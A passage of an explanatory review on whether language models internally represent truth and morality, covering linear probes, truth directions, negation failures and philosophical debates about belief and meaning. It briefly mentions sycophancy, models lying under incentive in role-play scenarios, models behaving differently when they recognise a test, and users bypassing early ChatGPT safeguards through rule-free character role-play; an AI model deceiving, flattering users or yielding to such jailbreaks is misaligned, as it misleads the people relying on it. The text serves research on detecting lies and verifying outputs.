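# Whether language models represent truth and morality, and what verifying their outputs requires

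## What is being asked, and how it can be measured

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting a likely next word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. People ask them about facts and about how to treat one another, and the answers are equally fluent whether they are right or wrong. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether anything inside these programs represents what is true or morally right. If a model has an internal signal of truth that engineers can read reliably, they could use it to catch errors and lies. Otherwise, users have to check the answers some other way.

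### Next words, layers and hidden states

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the opening "The capital of Australia is", it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it picks one of the likelier tokens, appends it and runs the model again. In training, developers give the model the beginning of a passage and slightly adjust its internal numbers so that the token that actually follows gets a higher probability next time. This procedure doesn't directly test whether the text is true. If "Sydney" followed those words more often than "Canberra" in the training text, a model that predicted that text well would give "Sydney" the higher probability.

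This training yields a base model, which predicts text. Companies then use post-training to make it follow instructions. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model produces several answers to one prompt, people rate them, and developers adjust the model to produce more answers like those rated higher. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, note that such methods make models more conversational and also better at telling users what they want to hear. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model changes its answer to agree with the user.

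Between the input and the prediction sits a stack of layers. The model turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers, and every layer adds something to that vector. Part of the addition comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and part from a small neural network that works on each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on how models work internally, write the step (leaving out some rescaling) as a running sum:

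h after the layer = h before the layer + attention output + network output

The hidden state is the vector h at a given token and layer. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small post-trained model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state. Experimenters often take the hidden state at the full stop that ends a statement. Attention carries information only forwards, so the last position can draw on the whole sentence.

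### Probes and interventions

Any one of those 4,096 numbers need not stand for anything a person could name, so many researchers look for directions in the space of hidden states. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction in that space, and the further a hidden state lies along it, the more strongly the concept is present. Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others.

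The usual tool for finding a direction is a linear probe, a small classifier that a researcher trains on hidden states with known labels. The model itself stays as it was. For truth, the probe has the form

p = sigmoid(w·h), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the hidden state minus the average hidden state of the training examples, and w is a list of weights of the same length. The product w·h is the sum of the entries of h, each multiplied by the matching weight in w. The sigmoid maps this sum to p, a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that the statement is true. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) fit a separate w at each layer and call it that layer's truth direction.

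Suppose hidden states had two numbers instead of thousands. A researcher runs four labelled statements through the model and trains a probe on the resulting hidden states. Training gives the two numbers equal weight, say w = (1, 1). The last row holds a statement that was not used in training.

| Statement | Label | h | w·h | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | true | (3, −1) | 2 | 0.88 |
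| Cairo is in Egypt | true | (−1, 3) | 2 | 0.88 |
| Paris is in Peru | false | (1, −3) | −2 | 0.12 |
| Cairo is in Norway | false | (−3, 1) | −2 | 0.12 |
| Nairobi is in Kenya | new | (2, −1) | 1 | 0.73 |

Neither number separates true statements from false ones by itself. The first, for example, is higher for "Paris is in Peru" than for "Cairo is in Egypt". Their sum does separate them, and the fitted line is the set of points where that sum is zero. The probe, which receives only h and not the sentence, places the new statement on the true side of the line with p = 0.73.

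Real probes have far more weights than this one. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe with 4,096 weights on 1,116 simple statements about cities. With so many weights and so few statements, a linear probe can fit almost any labelling, including a random one, so it should be judged by its score on statements held back from training (478 in this case). Barez and colleagues also recommend training a second probe on random labels as a baseline.

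Researchers usually report that score as AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. A value of 0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect, and a value near 0 means the probe ranks the statements in reverse. The toy example contains four true-false pairs of labelled statements, and the probe orders all four correctly, so its AUROC is 1. Transfer is the same measurement on a different kind of statement. A probe trained on sentences about cities ought to work on "37 + 15 = 52" as well if it has picked up truth, but it will not if it has only picked up which city and country names go together.

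In an intervention, the experimenter changes the hidden state while the model is running and checks whether the model's answer changes. One method is to remove a direction from the hidden state. For the Nairobi statement, removing the component along (1, 1) moves the state from (2, −1) to (1.5, −1.5), where the probe gives exactly 0.5. Another method, steering, adds or subtracts a multiple of the direction. Subtracting (1, 1) from the original state moves it to (1, −2), and p falls to 0.27. These shifts in p follow from arithmetic alone, so the test is whether the model, continuing from the altered state, now answers "false". A third method, activation patching, copies part of the hidden state from one sentence into the processing of another.

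Probes need labels, so they can find only what researchers thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second network that learns a large dictionary of vectors and rebuilds each hidden state as a weighted sum of a few of them. Researchers call these vectors features and label them afterwards by looking at the texts on which each one is most active.

### Four claims about truth

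The statement "the model knows that this is false" can mean several things, and evidence for one meaning is often poor evidence for another.

The weakest claim is that a probe can read truth from the hidden state. A high score shows that hidden states differ systematically between the true and false statements in the test, but not what the difference is. In the toy example, every true statement pairs a city with a country that often appears beside it in print, so the fitted line could instead be detecting names that often appear together. Herrmann and Levinstein explain that better datasets only partly solve this problem, because test items have to be settled facts, and for settled facts truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to confirm online or being what most Westerners believe.

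A linear readout can also overstate what a model has learned, because a rich enough random mixture of the inputs makes nearly all their information linearly readable. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, passed pairs of numbers through a fixed random scrambling and then through an untrained neural network. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear readout recovered the original pair almost perfectly. Their experiments used simulations and image models, so for language models the result is only a warning. It fits the advice in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) to ask separately whether information is present, whether a linear probe can read it, and how complex a probe must be to read it.

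A stronger claim is that the model uses the property in answering. A probe can't establish this, because it can also detect information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. Interventions can test the claim, though Barez and colleagues point out that they can mislead. If removing a direction doesn't change the answers, the model may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere, and if the answers get worse, the removal may have damaged other concepts along with the intended one.

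A further claim is that the state counts as a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein set four conditions for this: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use. They look for belief inside the model because they doubt that its behaviour provides enough evidence. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) uses only the model's behaviour. Smolin and Wilder start from the interpretationist view, on which a system has beliefs if treating it as a rational believer predicts its actions well enough. In one of their three settings, the model reads a patient's data and judges whether to test for kidney disease. They ask it 16 differently worded questions about each of 500 patients, some asking for a probability, some for a decision, and some for a bet at stated odds. They then try to find one number per patient, between 0 and 1, that predicts the answers they withheld,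 and for the most capable models this largely succeeds. Two researchers can therefore both report that a model "believes" something when one has measured a vector and the other a pattern in its answers. I expect the two measures to agree often, but this isn't guaranteed.

The remaining claim is that the model says what it believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separates accuracy, meaning that a model's beliefs match the facts, from honesty, and argues that developers often mistake tests of accuracy for tests of honesty. A model that sincerely repeats a common error is honest but inaccurate. The benchmark, as *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes it, contains over 1,500 examples in which experimenters first elicit what the model believes and then see whether it contradicts that belief under pressure to lie. Where the prompt itself supplies the facts, they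 skip the first step. The elicited "belief" is itself an output, the one the model gives when it isn't under pressure. Role-play complicates the comparison further. A model speaking as a medieval physician may assert things about the four humours that it would deny in its ordinary voice, and *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) examines whether such a model believes what it says in the role.

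All four claims depend on distinguishing whether a statement is true from whether the model takes it to be true. Poulis and colleagues define truth as agreement with the label in the dataset, but a lie detector needs to measure what the model takes to be true. The two differ only where the model is mistaken. A dataset of easy facts contains few such cases, so a probe can score close to 1 on it without showing which of the two it measures. If a model takes Sydney to be the capital of Australia, a perfect probe for truth would reject the statement "Sydney is the capital of Australia", while a perfect probe for the model's own view would accept it. Most of the probes that Poulis and colleagues discuss measure the truth of a statement in the input. A separate line of work has a third target, which is signs that the model's own answer is correct.

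### Three senses of representing moral content

These distinctions also apply to moral questions, which add another. Suppose a short text describes a nurse who tells a dying patient that his son is on his way, though she knows the son is in prison. A model might detect that the text raises a moral issue, which a weather report does not. It might predict what people would say about the nurse. Or it might be right about whether she acted wrongly.

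Experimenters can test recognition against labels from readers, who will mostly agree that the story is about lying and kindness. They can test prediction against a survey if they specify whose judgements they mean, since Danish students and Brazilian pensioners may answer differently and either group's views may change in twenty years. Predicting judgements is different from being right, because a model trained on the newspapers of a slave-owning society could predict that society's verdicts perfectly and be wrong about slavery. There is no answer key for morality that everyone accepts, and some philosophers deny that there are moral facts for one to record. Every score for "moral accuracy" therefore compares the model's verdicts with somebody else's, and it measures rightness only to the extent that those people's verdicts are right.

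Information about moral judgments can also be decoded from a model's hidden state without the model using it. For example, a probe might detect that most people would condemn the nurse, while the model's advice to her depends on something else, such as the tone of her question.

### Verification

Verifying an output means establishing that it is correct using evidence independent of the model's own assertion. Running a program against tests verifies it for the cases the tests cover. Opening a cited court judgment and finding the quoted passage there verifies the quotation. Asking the model whether it is sure only produces another assertion. Asking a second model helps less than it seems to, because two models trained on much the same text can make the same mistake. It is unclear what would count as independent evidence for a moral verdict.

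Evidence about a model's internals can help show how it produced an answer, whether the answer was sincere, and whether the model will do as well on unfamiliar material. Barez and colleagues observe that two models with identical outputs may compute them quite differently, one by a method that carries over to new cases and the other by a brittle shortcut. They add that a model may recognise a test and behave differently in it. Checking whether a particular answer is correct, however, requires comparing it with the world. In the Australian example, an excellent probe for the model's own view could give "Sydney is the capital of Australia" a p of 0.95, and the statement would still be false. Similarly, a program that passes a thorough set of tests is fit for use on the tested cases, whatever happened in the model's hidden states.

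An internal signal can become evidence of correctness only if someone compares it with many answers that people or software have already verified, and finds that it is high for the right answers and low for the wrong ones. That comparison justifies trusting the signal on similar questions, but whether it also works on other kinds of questions has to be tested separately.

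## Philosophical arguments about whether a text predictor can represent truth or morality

An internal signal of truth can help with checking a language model's outputs only if the model can have one. Several philosophers and linguists doubt that it can, because of how developers train models rather than because of measurements of hidden states. Some argue that a program that learns from text alone can't mean anything by its words. Others argue that it can't use the concepts of true and false, or that it is indifferent to whether its statements are true.

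### Form without meaning

A sentence has to mean something before it can be true or false. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system that learns only from text can't learn what sentences mean (NLU stands for natural language understanding). They call anything observable about language its form, including ink marks, bytes and movements of the mouth. Meaning, as they define it, is a relation between forms and something outside language:

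M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions, I is the set of communicative intents (what speakers want to get across), and M is the set of pairs (e, i) in which a speaker can use expression e to convey intent i. Someone who says "Open the window!" has an actual window in mind. Expressions also have a conventional meaning that stays the same across conversations, and Bender and Koller require that this meaning be testable for truth against a model of the world. They argue that no amount of text is enough to learn M, because text contains the expressions but not the intents or the things in the world that the intents are about.

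In Bender and Koller's best-known illustration, two English speakers live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns to predict one speaker's replies from statistical patterns, then cuts the cable and answers in that speaker's place. The octopus manages small talk, but when the other islander describes a catapult for coconuts and asks for suggestions, it can only return a phrase that followed similar messages before, such as "Cool idea, great job!" When a bear chases her and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it has nothing useful to send. Bender and Koller conclude that the islander supplied the meaning of the earlier replies herself. GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, answered "You're not going to get away with this!" when they gave it the bear question.

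Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears. This suggests that the octopus fails partly because it has overheard only two people, whereas a model's training text contains thousands of pages about bears, sticks and spears. But the chatbots' advice doesn't refute an argument about what text alone can teach, because developers also train them on human ratings and often on images.

*The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* goes further, arguing that words mean something on a given occasion only if the speaker has certain intentions and other attitudes, and that a model that has processed only text can't form the intention to refer to a coconut. Critics reply that a speaker needs less than this to refer to something. A person who can't tell an elm from a beech still refers to elms with the word "elm", because other speakers can tell them apart. Herrmann and Levinstein mention a reply of this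 kind by Mandelkern and Linzen, and another by Piantadosi and Hill, who locate meaning in the roles that concepts play inside a system. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) accepts that a language model can't by itself carry out instructions in the world, but holds that it could in principle match a human speaker's mastery of language.

Bender and Koller also predict that the octopus could not pick out the object a word refers to if someone put several objects in front of it. According to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), researchers can map word vectors from language models precisely onto vectors from vision models, and can then use a word's representation to retrieve the right visual concept. Text therefore seems to carry a good deal of information about how things in the world are related. A defender of the octopus argument can answer that somebody has to build the map, and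 that the octopus has no way to do so.

### Measuring words against the world

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, discusses belief and takes no position on meaning. He distinguishes the bare model, which only continues text, from the system around it, such as a chatbot. The bare model continues "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong", a sentence about Frodo Baggins going home with "the Shire", and "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star". For a reader, these continuations concern the real Moon, an invented country and the wording of a nursery rhyme, but the bare model performs the same operation each time.

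Shanahan argues that a system can have beliefs about the world only if it can tell truth from falsehood, which includes revising its beliefs when evidence from the world goes against them. People can check a claim against standards outside themselves by looking, consulting a reference work, asking an expert or arguing the point with friends. The bare model can't compare its words with reality or with any other outside standard, such as agreement with fellow speakers, so it can't use "true" and "false" in anything like the way people do. Shanahan allows that the model stores knowledge, as an encyclopaedia does, but he distinguishes knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" from knowing where Burundi is.

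He leaves open whether an AI system could have beliefs. He thinks it is more reasonable to speak of belief when a system regularly consults outside sources and corrects itself, or when it controls a robot that perceives its surroundings. This depends on the details of the system, because a model that labels a photograph "dog" may be responding to a kennel in the picture rather than to the dog. Many of today's chatbots search the web and run programs, so his objection to a language model on its own doesn't automatically apply to them.

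Shanahan at one point makes the stronger claim that the bare model's internal mechanisms "cannot in themselves be sensitive to the truth or otherwise" of its words. This doesn't follow from the lack of outside contact. A prisoner with a large library can't compare the books with the world, but she can notice that ten atlases agree with one another and with the travel diaries, while one pamphlet contradicts them all. She would often be right about which to trust. Whether a model's hidden states do something comparable is an empirical question. Shanahan himself treats a model's capacity for logic as an empirical question. Logical inference works whatever the premises are about, so he doesn't object that a model has no world to reason about, and he holds that people could fully trust a bare model's deductions if they took it apart and found a mechanism that follows the rules of logic.

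### Indifference to truth

Several philosophers make the related argument that chatbots produce "bullshit", Harry Frankfurt's technical term for statements made without caring whether they are true. A liar, by contrast, has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it. As *Learning from AI's Bullshit* (Landes, 2025) presents the case, a model asked for the capital of Canada picks likely next words, and nothing in it cares whether they name the right city. On this view, the usual term "hallucination" is misleading because it implies a fault in a process that normally aims at truth. Proponents distinguish soft bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth, from hard bullshit, which also requires an intention to mislead the audience about what the speaker is doing. The charge of soft bullshit is easier to defend because it doesn't assume that models have intentions.

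Landes argues that people can't learn from bullshit in the way they can learn from lies. If a friend always understates how long he sleeps, we can infer from his claim to have slept three hours that he slept longer, but we can infer nothing about his sleep if he is bullshitting. Bullshit can still prompt people to look for themselves. Landes imagines a bored museum visitor who makes up a remark about a Monet, and a companion who then studies the painting and sees that the remark is right. He concludes that people should use models for matters they can check themselves, which is similar to other proposals to restrict how models are used.

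The claim that unchecked bullshit provides no evidence is too strong when applied to models. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, give the example of animal tracks in snow, which carry information about the local wildlife although the snow knows nothing. A model's answers could likewise be good evidence without any concern for truth, but how good has to be measured. If the argument that models lack this concern succeeds, it removes a different reason for trust, the expectation that a sincere speaker will try to get things right in untested cases.

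### Truth as a means to prediction

Herrmann and Levinstein object that Shanahan infers how a system works from what its developers trained it to do. Natural selection favoured whatever helped human ancestors reproduce, and it produced creatures who track the truth in some domains because doing so was useful. Tracking truth could also help a text predictor. For example, representing what heat does to ice is useful for continuing a story in which someone leaves ice in a hot pan. Experimenters can study how such a representation might arise by training a small model on text whose truth they control. The analogy with evolution doesn't show that such representations do arise, and Herrmann and Levinstein claim only that the possibility deserves to be taken seriously. They then set out four conditions that a hidden state would have to meet to count as a belief, all of which come in degrees.

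Accuracy requires the state to match the facts on questions where the model should have true beliefs. This condition excludes states that couldn't help explain why the model succeeds. Test items have to be settled facts, so Herrmann and Levinstein would not use "Keynesian economics is broadly correct" or "humans have free will".

Coherence requires the state to be logically consistent and to stay the same when a sentence is reworded. If it marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false, and it should treat "the cup is to the right of the dog" like "the dog is to the left of the cup". This excludes states that respond to surface features of a sentence, but a state that tracked what is true in Tolkien's novels could still be perfectly coherent.

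Uniformity requires that one method of reading a model's internal state work across subjects. A model would fail this condition if truth lay along one direction for sentences about cities and the reverse direction for sentences about numbers, though it might still track truth within each subject. Herrmann and Levinstein include the condition because people want to know what a model takes to be true when they don't know the answer themselves, and a method that works only on familiar subjects can't be used for that.

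The use criterion requires that the state influence the output as a belief would, which excludes information in the hidden state that has no effect. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain. If experimenters shift its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity and it then recommends a newspaper, the state was probably functioning as a belief. It is generally hard to predict how a belief should affect the output, because a deceptive model also benefits from true beliefs but produces different outputs from an honest one.

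Probes trained by the computer scientists Azaria and Mitchell found a state that met the condition of accuracy but not that of coherence. The probes did well on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France", but their training data contained no negated sentences. When Herrmann and Levinstein tested the probes on negated sentences, accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, depending on the layer and the training method. Some training on other negated sentences didn't fix the problem. A detector for names that often appear together would fail in the same way, because "Paris is not the capital of France" contains the same two names.

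### Whether the norms of belief apply

Hofweber and colleagues accept, for the sake of argument, that models represent the world, but deny that a bare model, one that has learned only to predict text, has beliefs. They argue that a belief is correct only if it is true. Someone who falsely believes they are head chef at a French restaurant is mistaken, even if the belief makes them more confident in the kitchen, but someone who only imagines it is not. In a bare model, every internal state serves to improve the predictions. A simple but false picture of the world might do that better than a true one, and it would not be defective for being false. If this is right, a state could pass all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's tests without being a belief.

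A difficulty for the argument is that similar reasoning would make reproduction, not truth, the standard for human mental states, since evolution selected human brains for reproduction. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear exactly what makes truth the standard for a state.

Hofweber and colleagues think that later training can make truth the standard for a model's internal states. When raters reward truthful answers, training selects internal states partly because they contribute to truthfulness, and those states may then become beliefs. The same could happen if a camera keeps the states responsive to the world, or if developers choose the training text because it is true, but not if the text merely happens to be true. Shanahan thinks human feedback changes much less. In his view, the model still estimates likely words, but now ones that raters would approve of. Hofweber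 and colleagues concede part of this, since raters can reward only what they themselves believe to be true.

Their distinction affects whether a model that contradicts itself should be called irrational. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational, but a toaster isn't, because no norm of rationality applies to it. Hofweber and colleagues see no reason why a base model ought to be consistent, since it learns from text in which people contradict one another. But a model that developers have trained to be truthful ought to be consistent, because contradictory beliefs can't all be true.

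To apply the norm to degrees of belief, they define a credence, a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly a model believes a proposition p. Ask the model "Is it the case that p?" and add up the probabilities of every reply that amounts to yes, which gives as(p), and of every reply that amounts to no, which gives ds(p). Then

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

Dividing by the total probability of assent and dissent leaves out evasive replies. If a model asked about p gives 0.6 to assent, 0.2 to dissent and 0.2 to changing the subject, its credence in p is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. If it gives 0.4 each to assent and dissent when asked about the negation of p, its credence in the negation is 0.5. The two credences sum to 1.25, but the probabilities of a claim and its negation must sum to 1, so the model's credences are incoherent. The definition captures only what a model reveals when asked, and Hofweber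 and colleagues say it would fail for a model that can lie.

### Truth inside a conversation

All the views so far assume that truth involves a relation between words and the world. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, drop that assumption. They follow the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that a sentence's meaning is its role in reasoning, including what supports it, what follows from it and what it rules out. For example, calling an apple green rules out calling it red. To call a claim true is to express commitment to it, and a community of speakers settles whether the commitment was correct by holding one another to account. Arai and Tsugawa think this account suits chatbots well because human ratings act as sanctions that make some outputs correct and others incorrect.

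For example, they say that if someone replaced every "Apples are red" in the training text with "Apples are rainbow-colored", the model would probably come to "believe" that apples are rainbow-colored. They infer that nothing guarantees a link between the model and the world. But the example fits the opposite view equally well. A child who had never seen an apple and whose picture books all had the same misprint would form a false belief about apples, and a belief has to be about apples to be false about them. Herrmann and Levinstein similarly describe control of training data as a power to trick a model into terrible beliefs.

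A theory that makes truth depend on consensus also has trouble with shared mistakes. If every rater approves of the same error, no one can detect it from the ratings alone, and someone has to appeal to a wider community or to the things being described. Arai and Tsugawa also acknowledge that Brandom's theory needs separate, logically related propositions, while models work with continuous vectors, and that it remains open whether models use concepts in reasoning at all.

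### Right and wrong

In a 2023 essay in Communications of the ACM, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that ChatGPT does not represent morality. He writes that it is "never reasoning about right and wrong" and that its answers depend on how the words in a prompt resemble words in the training text and in the human ratings. He says nobody should trust it for moral advice. His evidence is that users easily bypassed its safeguards. They got it to write text that condoned violence and, by having it play a character without rules, to invent studies against vaccines.

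These cases show that the safeguards of early 2023 depended on wording. The model may still have had a representation of harm that the role-play prevented from affecting the output. Such a representation could meet Herrmann and Levinstein's criterion of accuracy but fail their criterion of use. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which researchers read moral foundations, broad types of moral concern such as care and fairness, from hidden states. It also cites evidence that supports Marcus's view, including findings that some models adjust their moral justifications to fit the user's apparent identity.

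Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, sets a higher standard. To have an ethics of its own, an AI system must work out moral principles rather than merely apply those it was given, intend to act on them, and revise them when it finds inconsistencies. Lu defines these abilities by what a system can do and doesn't require consciousness. Lu's model is AlphaGo, which found Go strategies that professional players then studied. According to Lu, current language models fail because they produce moral judgements by predicting words and can't derive the principles they should follow. But the fact that they predict words doesn't settle whether they can derive principles, for the reason Herrmann and Levinstein give about truth. That needs to be tested, and the test would also have to rule out a facsimile, an answer that only looks like the product of moral reasoning.

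What a model would need to represent depends on what moral statements are about, and philosophers disagree about that.

Moral realists hold that some acts are right or wrong regardless of what anyone thinks. On this view, asking whether a model represents morality is like asking whether it represents truth, but it is harder to argue that tracking moral facts helps with prediction. Facts about ice affect what people write about ice, whereas moral facts would help a model predict text only if they affected what people write about morality, beyond the effect of people's opinions and customs. Realists can claim this if they think that people gradually discover moral facts, as many would say of the wrongness of slavery. If moral facts have no effects, as other realists think, a text predictor would get morality right only to the extent that its sources did. Error theorists agree that moral statements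 try to state facts but deny that there are any moral facts, so on their view a perfect truth probe would reject "Murder is wrong".

Expressivists hold that a moral statement primarily expresses an attitude, such as disapproval, or a commitment to act in some way. On this view, a model could represent perfectly that people disapprove of lying without disapproving of it itself, as an anthropologist can describe a taboo she doesn't share. Expressivists would therefore ask whether the model has anything like the attitude. Lu's conditions require neither desires nor feelings, so some expressivists would say the conditions leave out the essential part. Lu expects theories made for human ethics to need revision before they fit AI systems.

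If moral content is only human judgement, text is the right evidence for it, and Bender and Koller's worry that text leaves out the objects words refer to has less force. *LLMs grasp morality in concept* (2023) comes close to this position. When a model produces a verdict its developers dislike, the paper proposes reading it as a sign of a system of moral meaning that exists in society before treating it as an error to correct. It concludes that even models without safety training are already aligned with human values "in concept". Models aligned in this sense could still act badly, and this view gives no way to say that a whole society was wrong.

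### What experiments could show

Most of these arguments combine a claim about how models work, which experiments can help test, with a claim about what words such as "meaning" or "belief" require. Experiments are most informative when the true answer differs from the most common wording. In the Australian example, a state that follows truth would favour Canberra even though Sydney is the more frequent answer.

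| Argument | What experiments can test | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Bender and Koller | Whether text alone leaves a model unable to connect words with things | A model trained only on text picks out the right objects or solves new physical problems |
| Shanahan | Whether anything inside a bare model is sensitive to truth | A state follows truth where common wording points the other way |
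| Bullshit argument | Whether truth makes a difference to the output | Altering a state that tracks truth changes the answers as predicted |
| Herrmann and Levinstein | Whether models track truth with a belief-like state | Good methods keep finding only states that fail one of the conditions |
| Hofweber and colleagues | Whether training for truthfulness changes internal states | Such training leaves the states no more sensitive to truth, and credences no more coherent |
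| Arai and Tsugawa | Whether a model's states follow anything beyond text and ratings | A state marks a falsehood as false although most of the text and the raters endorse it |
| Marcus | Whether moral verdicts depend only on similar wording | Verdicts follow the morally relevant facts when the wording suggests otherwise |

No result in the table would force anyone to change a definition. Bender and Koller could respond to any success by saying that the model lacks communicative intent, and Shanahan could say that "know" properly applies only to creatures who share a world with other speakers.

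The same experimental result can support different conclusions about whether a model represents morality. Suppose researchers find a direction in a model's activations that separates acts most people condemn from acts they accept, and steering along it changes the model's verdicts. Someone who equates morality with human judgement could say that the model represents morality and uses it. A realist would ask whether the direction also correctly classifies acts that most people misjudge. An expressivist would ask whether it affects what the model does when nobody has asked for a verdict.

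## Probing studies that read truth from hidden states

The first probing studies of truth reported high scores, but later researchers found that many of those scores held only for sentences similar to the probes' training data. They disagree about why. The probes may have learned the wrong property, or the models may not represent truth in one consistent way.

### The first probes and the negation test

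In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell ran true and false statements through a language model and trained a small neural network to predict from the model's hidden states whether each statement was true. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler write in *Truth is Universal* (2024) that the network's high accuracy suggested that models represent internally whether a statement is true.

Burns, Ye, Klein and Steinhardt had already looked for such a signal without using labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, takes the hidden states h⁺ and h⁻ of a statement and its negation. It trains a probe p to make this quantity as small as possible, averaged over many pairs:

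(p(h⁺) + p(h⁻) − 1)² + min(p(h⁺), p(h⁻))²

The left-hand term is zero when the two probabilities sum to one, as the probabilities of a claim and its negation should. A probe that always output 0.5 would also meet that condition, so the right-hand term penalizes uncertainty. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a total of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

The method doesn't identify which end of its scale means "true", so researchers need at least a few labels to identify it. Properties other than truth also satisfy the condition. If most people would accept a statement, they would reject its negation, so a probe for popular opinion could do as well as a probe for truth.

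Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested both methods and found that they failed to generalise in basic ways. According to their short summary, *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, they used LLaMA-30B, an early open model from Meta. The supervised probes fell to roughly chance accuracy on sentences containing "not". Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had learned something that accompanies truth in the training sentences but not elsewhere. Marks and Tegmark then showed that a probe trained on both affirmative and negated statements about one topic works on other topics, but they did not establish why the negated statements were needed.

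### One direction for truth and one for polarity

Bürger and colleagues proposed an explanation. They call a statement's grammatical form, affirmative or negated, its polarity. They collected statements on six topics, such as the locations of cities and the meanings of Spanish words, and negated each one by inserting "not". They then ran the statements through Llama-3-8B-Instruct and approximated the hidden state at layer 12 as

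h ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τ·q·t_P

Here μ is the average hidden state for the topic, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and q is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The vector t_G is a general truth direction, which points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements. The vector t_P is a polarity-dependent direction, along which true statements lie further than false ones when they are affirmative, and the order is reversed when they are negated.

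The formula shows how a probe can fail on negated statements. Suppose μ is zero, t_G is (1, 0) and t_P is (0, 2). If a researcher uses only affirmative statements and takes the difference between the average true state and the average false state, the resulting probe points along t_G + t_P = (1, 2).

| Statement | h | Score along (1, 2) | Score along t_G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
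| Paris is in Peru (false) | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Peru (true) | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

The probe separates the affirmative statements perfectly and puts the negated ones in reverse order. In general, its score for a true negated statement is

(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

The probe labels negated statements correctly if t_G is longer than t_P. If t_P is longer, it labels true ones false and false ones true, and if the two are equally long, it does no better than chance.

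In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, t_G separated true from false statements, both affirmative and negated, with an AUROC of 0.98. Bürger and colleagues found a similar pair of directions in models from the Gemma, Mistral and Llama 2 families. They looked for more directions by adding German statements and statements joined with "and" or "or", but two directions still accounted for most of the variation related to truth. Vicidomini reports an especially clear reversal in a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026). A direction fitted to affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones, while a general direction scored 0.954 on the negated ones.

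Bürger and colleagues also tested their probe on lies. They gave the model 26 role-playing scenarios, each in one version with an incentive to lie and one without. In one scenario, an estate agent has to sell a house with hidden termites, and a buyer asks about insects. Of 208 replies, the first author classed 49 as clear lies and 55 as clearly truthful. The new probe, trained only on simple factual statements, classified 94% of these 104 replies correctly, compared with 79% for an ordinary logistic probe and 73% for contrast-consistent search. The new and logistic probes had both scored about 94% on simple statements about unfamiliar topics, so that test alone would not have shown the large difference between them. The result for lies is modest evidence, because it covers only 26 scenarios and leaves out every ambiguous reply.

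In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about each of six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B, but succeeded on four with Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five with Llama-3.1-70B, and all six with the post-trained version of Llama-3.1-70B. The choice of probe made little difference in the more capable models. Bao and colleagues infer that capable models represent truth more consistently. They attribute the failures on negated statements to the models, disputing Levinstein and Herrmann's view that the probing methods were at fault.

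This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success. They also probed each model at only one layer, and the choice of layer matters a great deal.

### How the result depends on the layer

Poulis and colleagues trained probes at every layer on nine tasks of graded difficulty. Six tasks use facts about city locations, and three use arithmetic. The scores below are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

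| Task | Example | Probe trained and tested on the same task |
|---|---|---|
| One fact | The city of Paris is in France. | Near perfect from layer 4 |
| One negated fact | The city of Paris is not in Australia. | Near perfect in early to middle layers |
| Two facts | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany. | Near perfect in early to middle layers |
| Counting, two cities | Exactly 2 of these are in France: Paris, Marseille. | Near perfect in early to middle layers |
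| Counting, five cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund. | About 0.8, in later layers |
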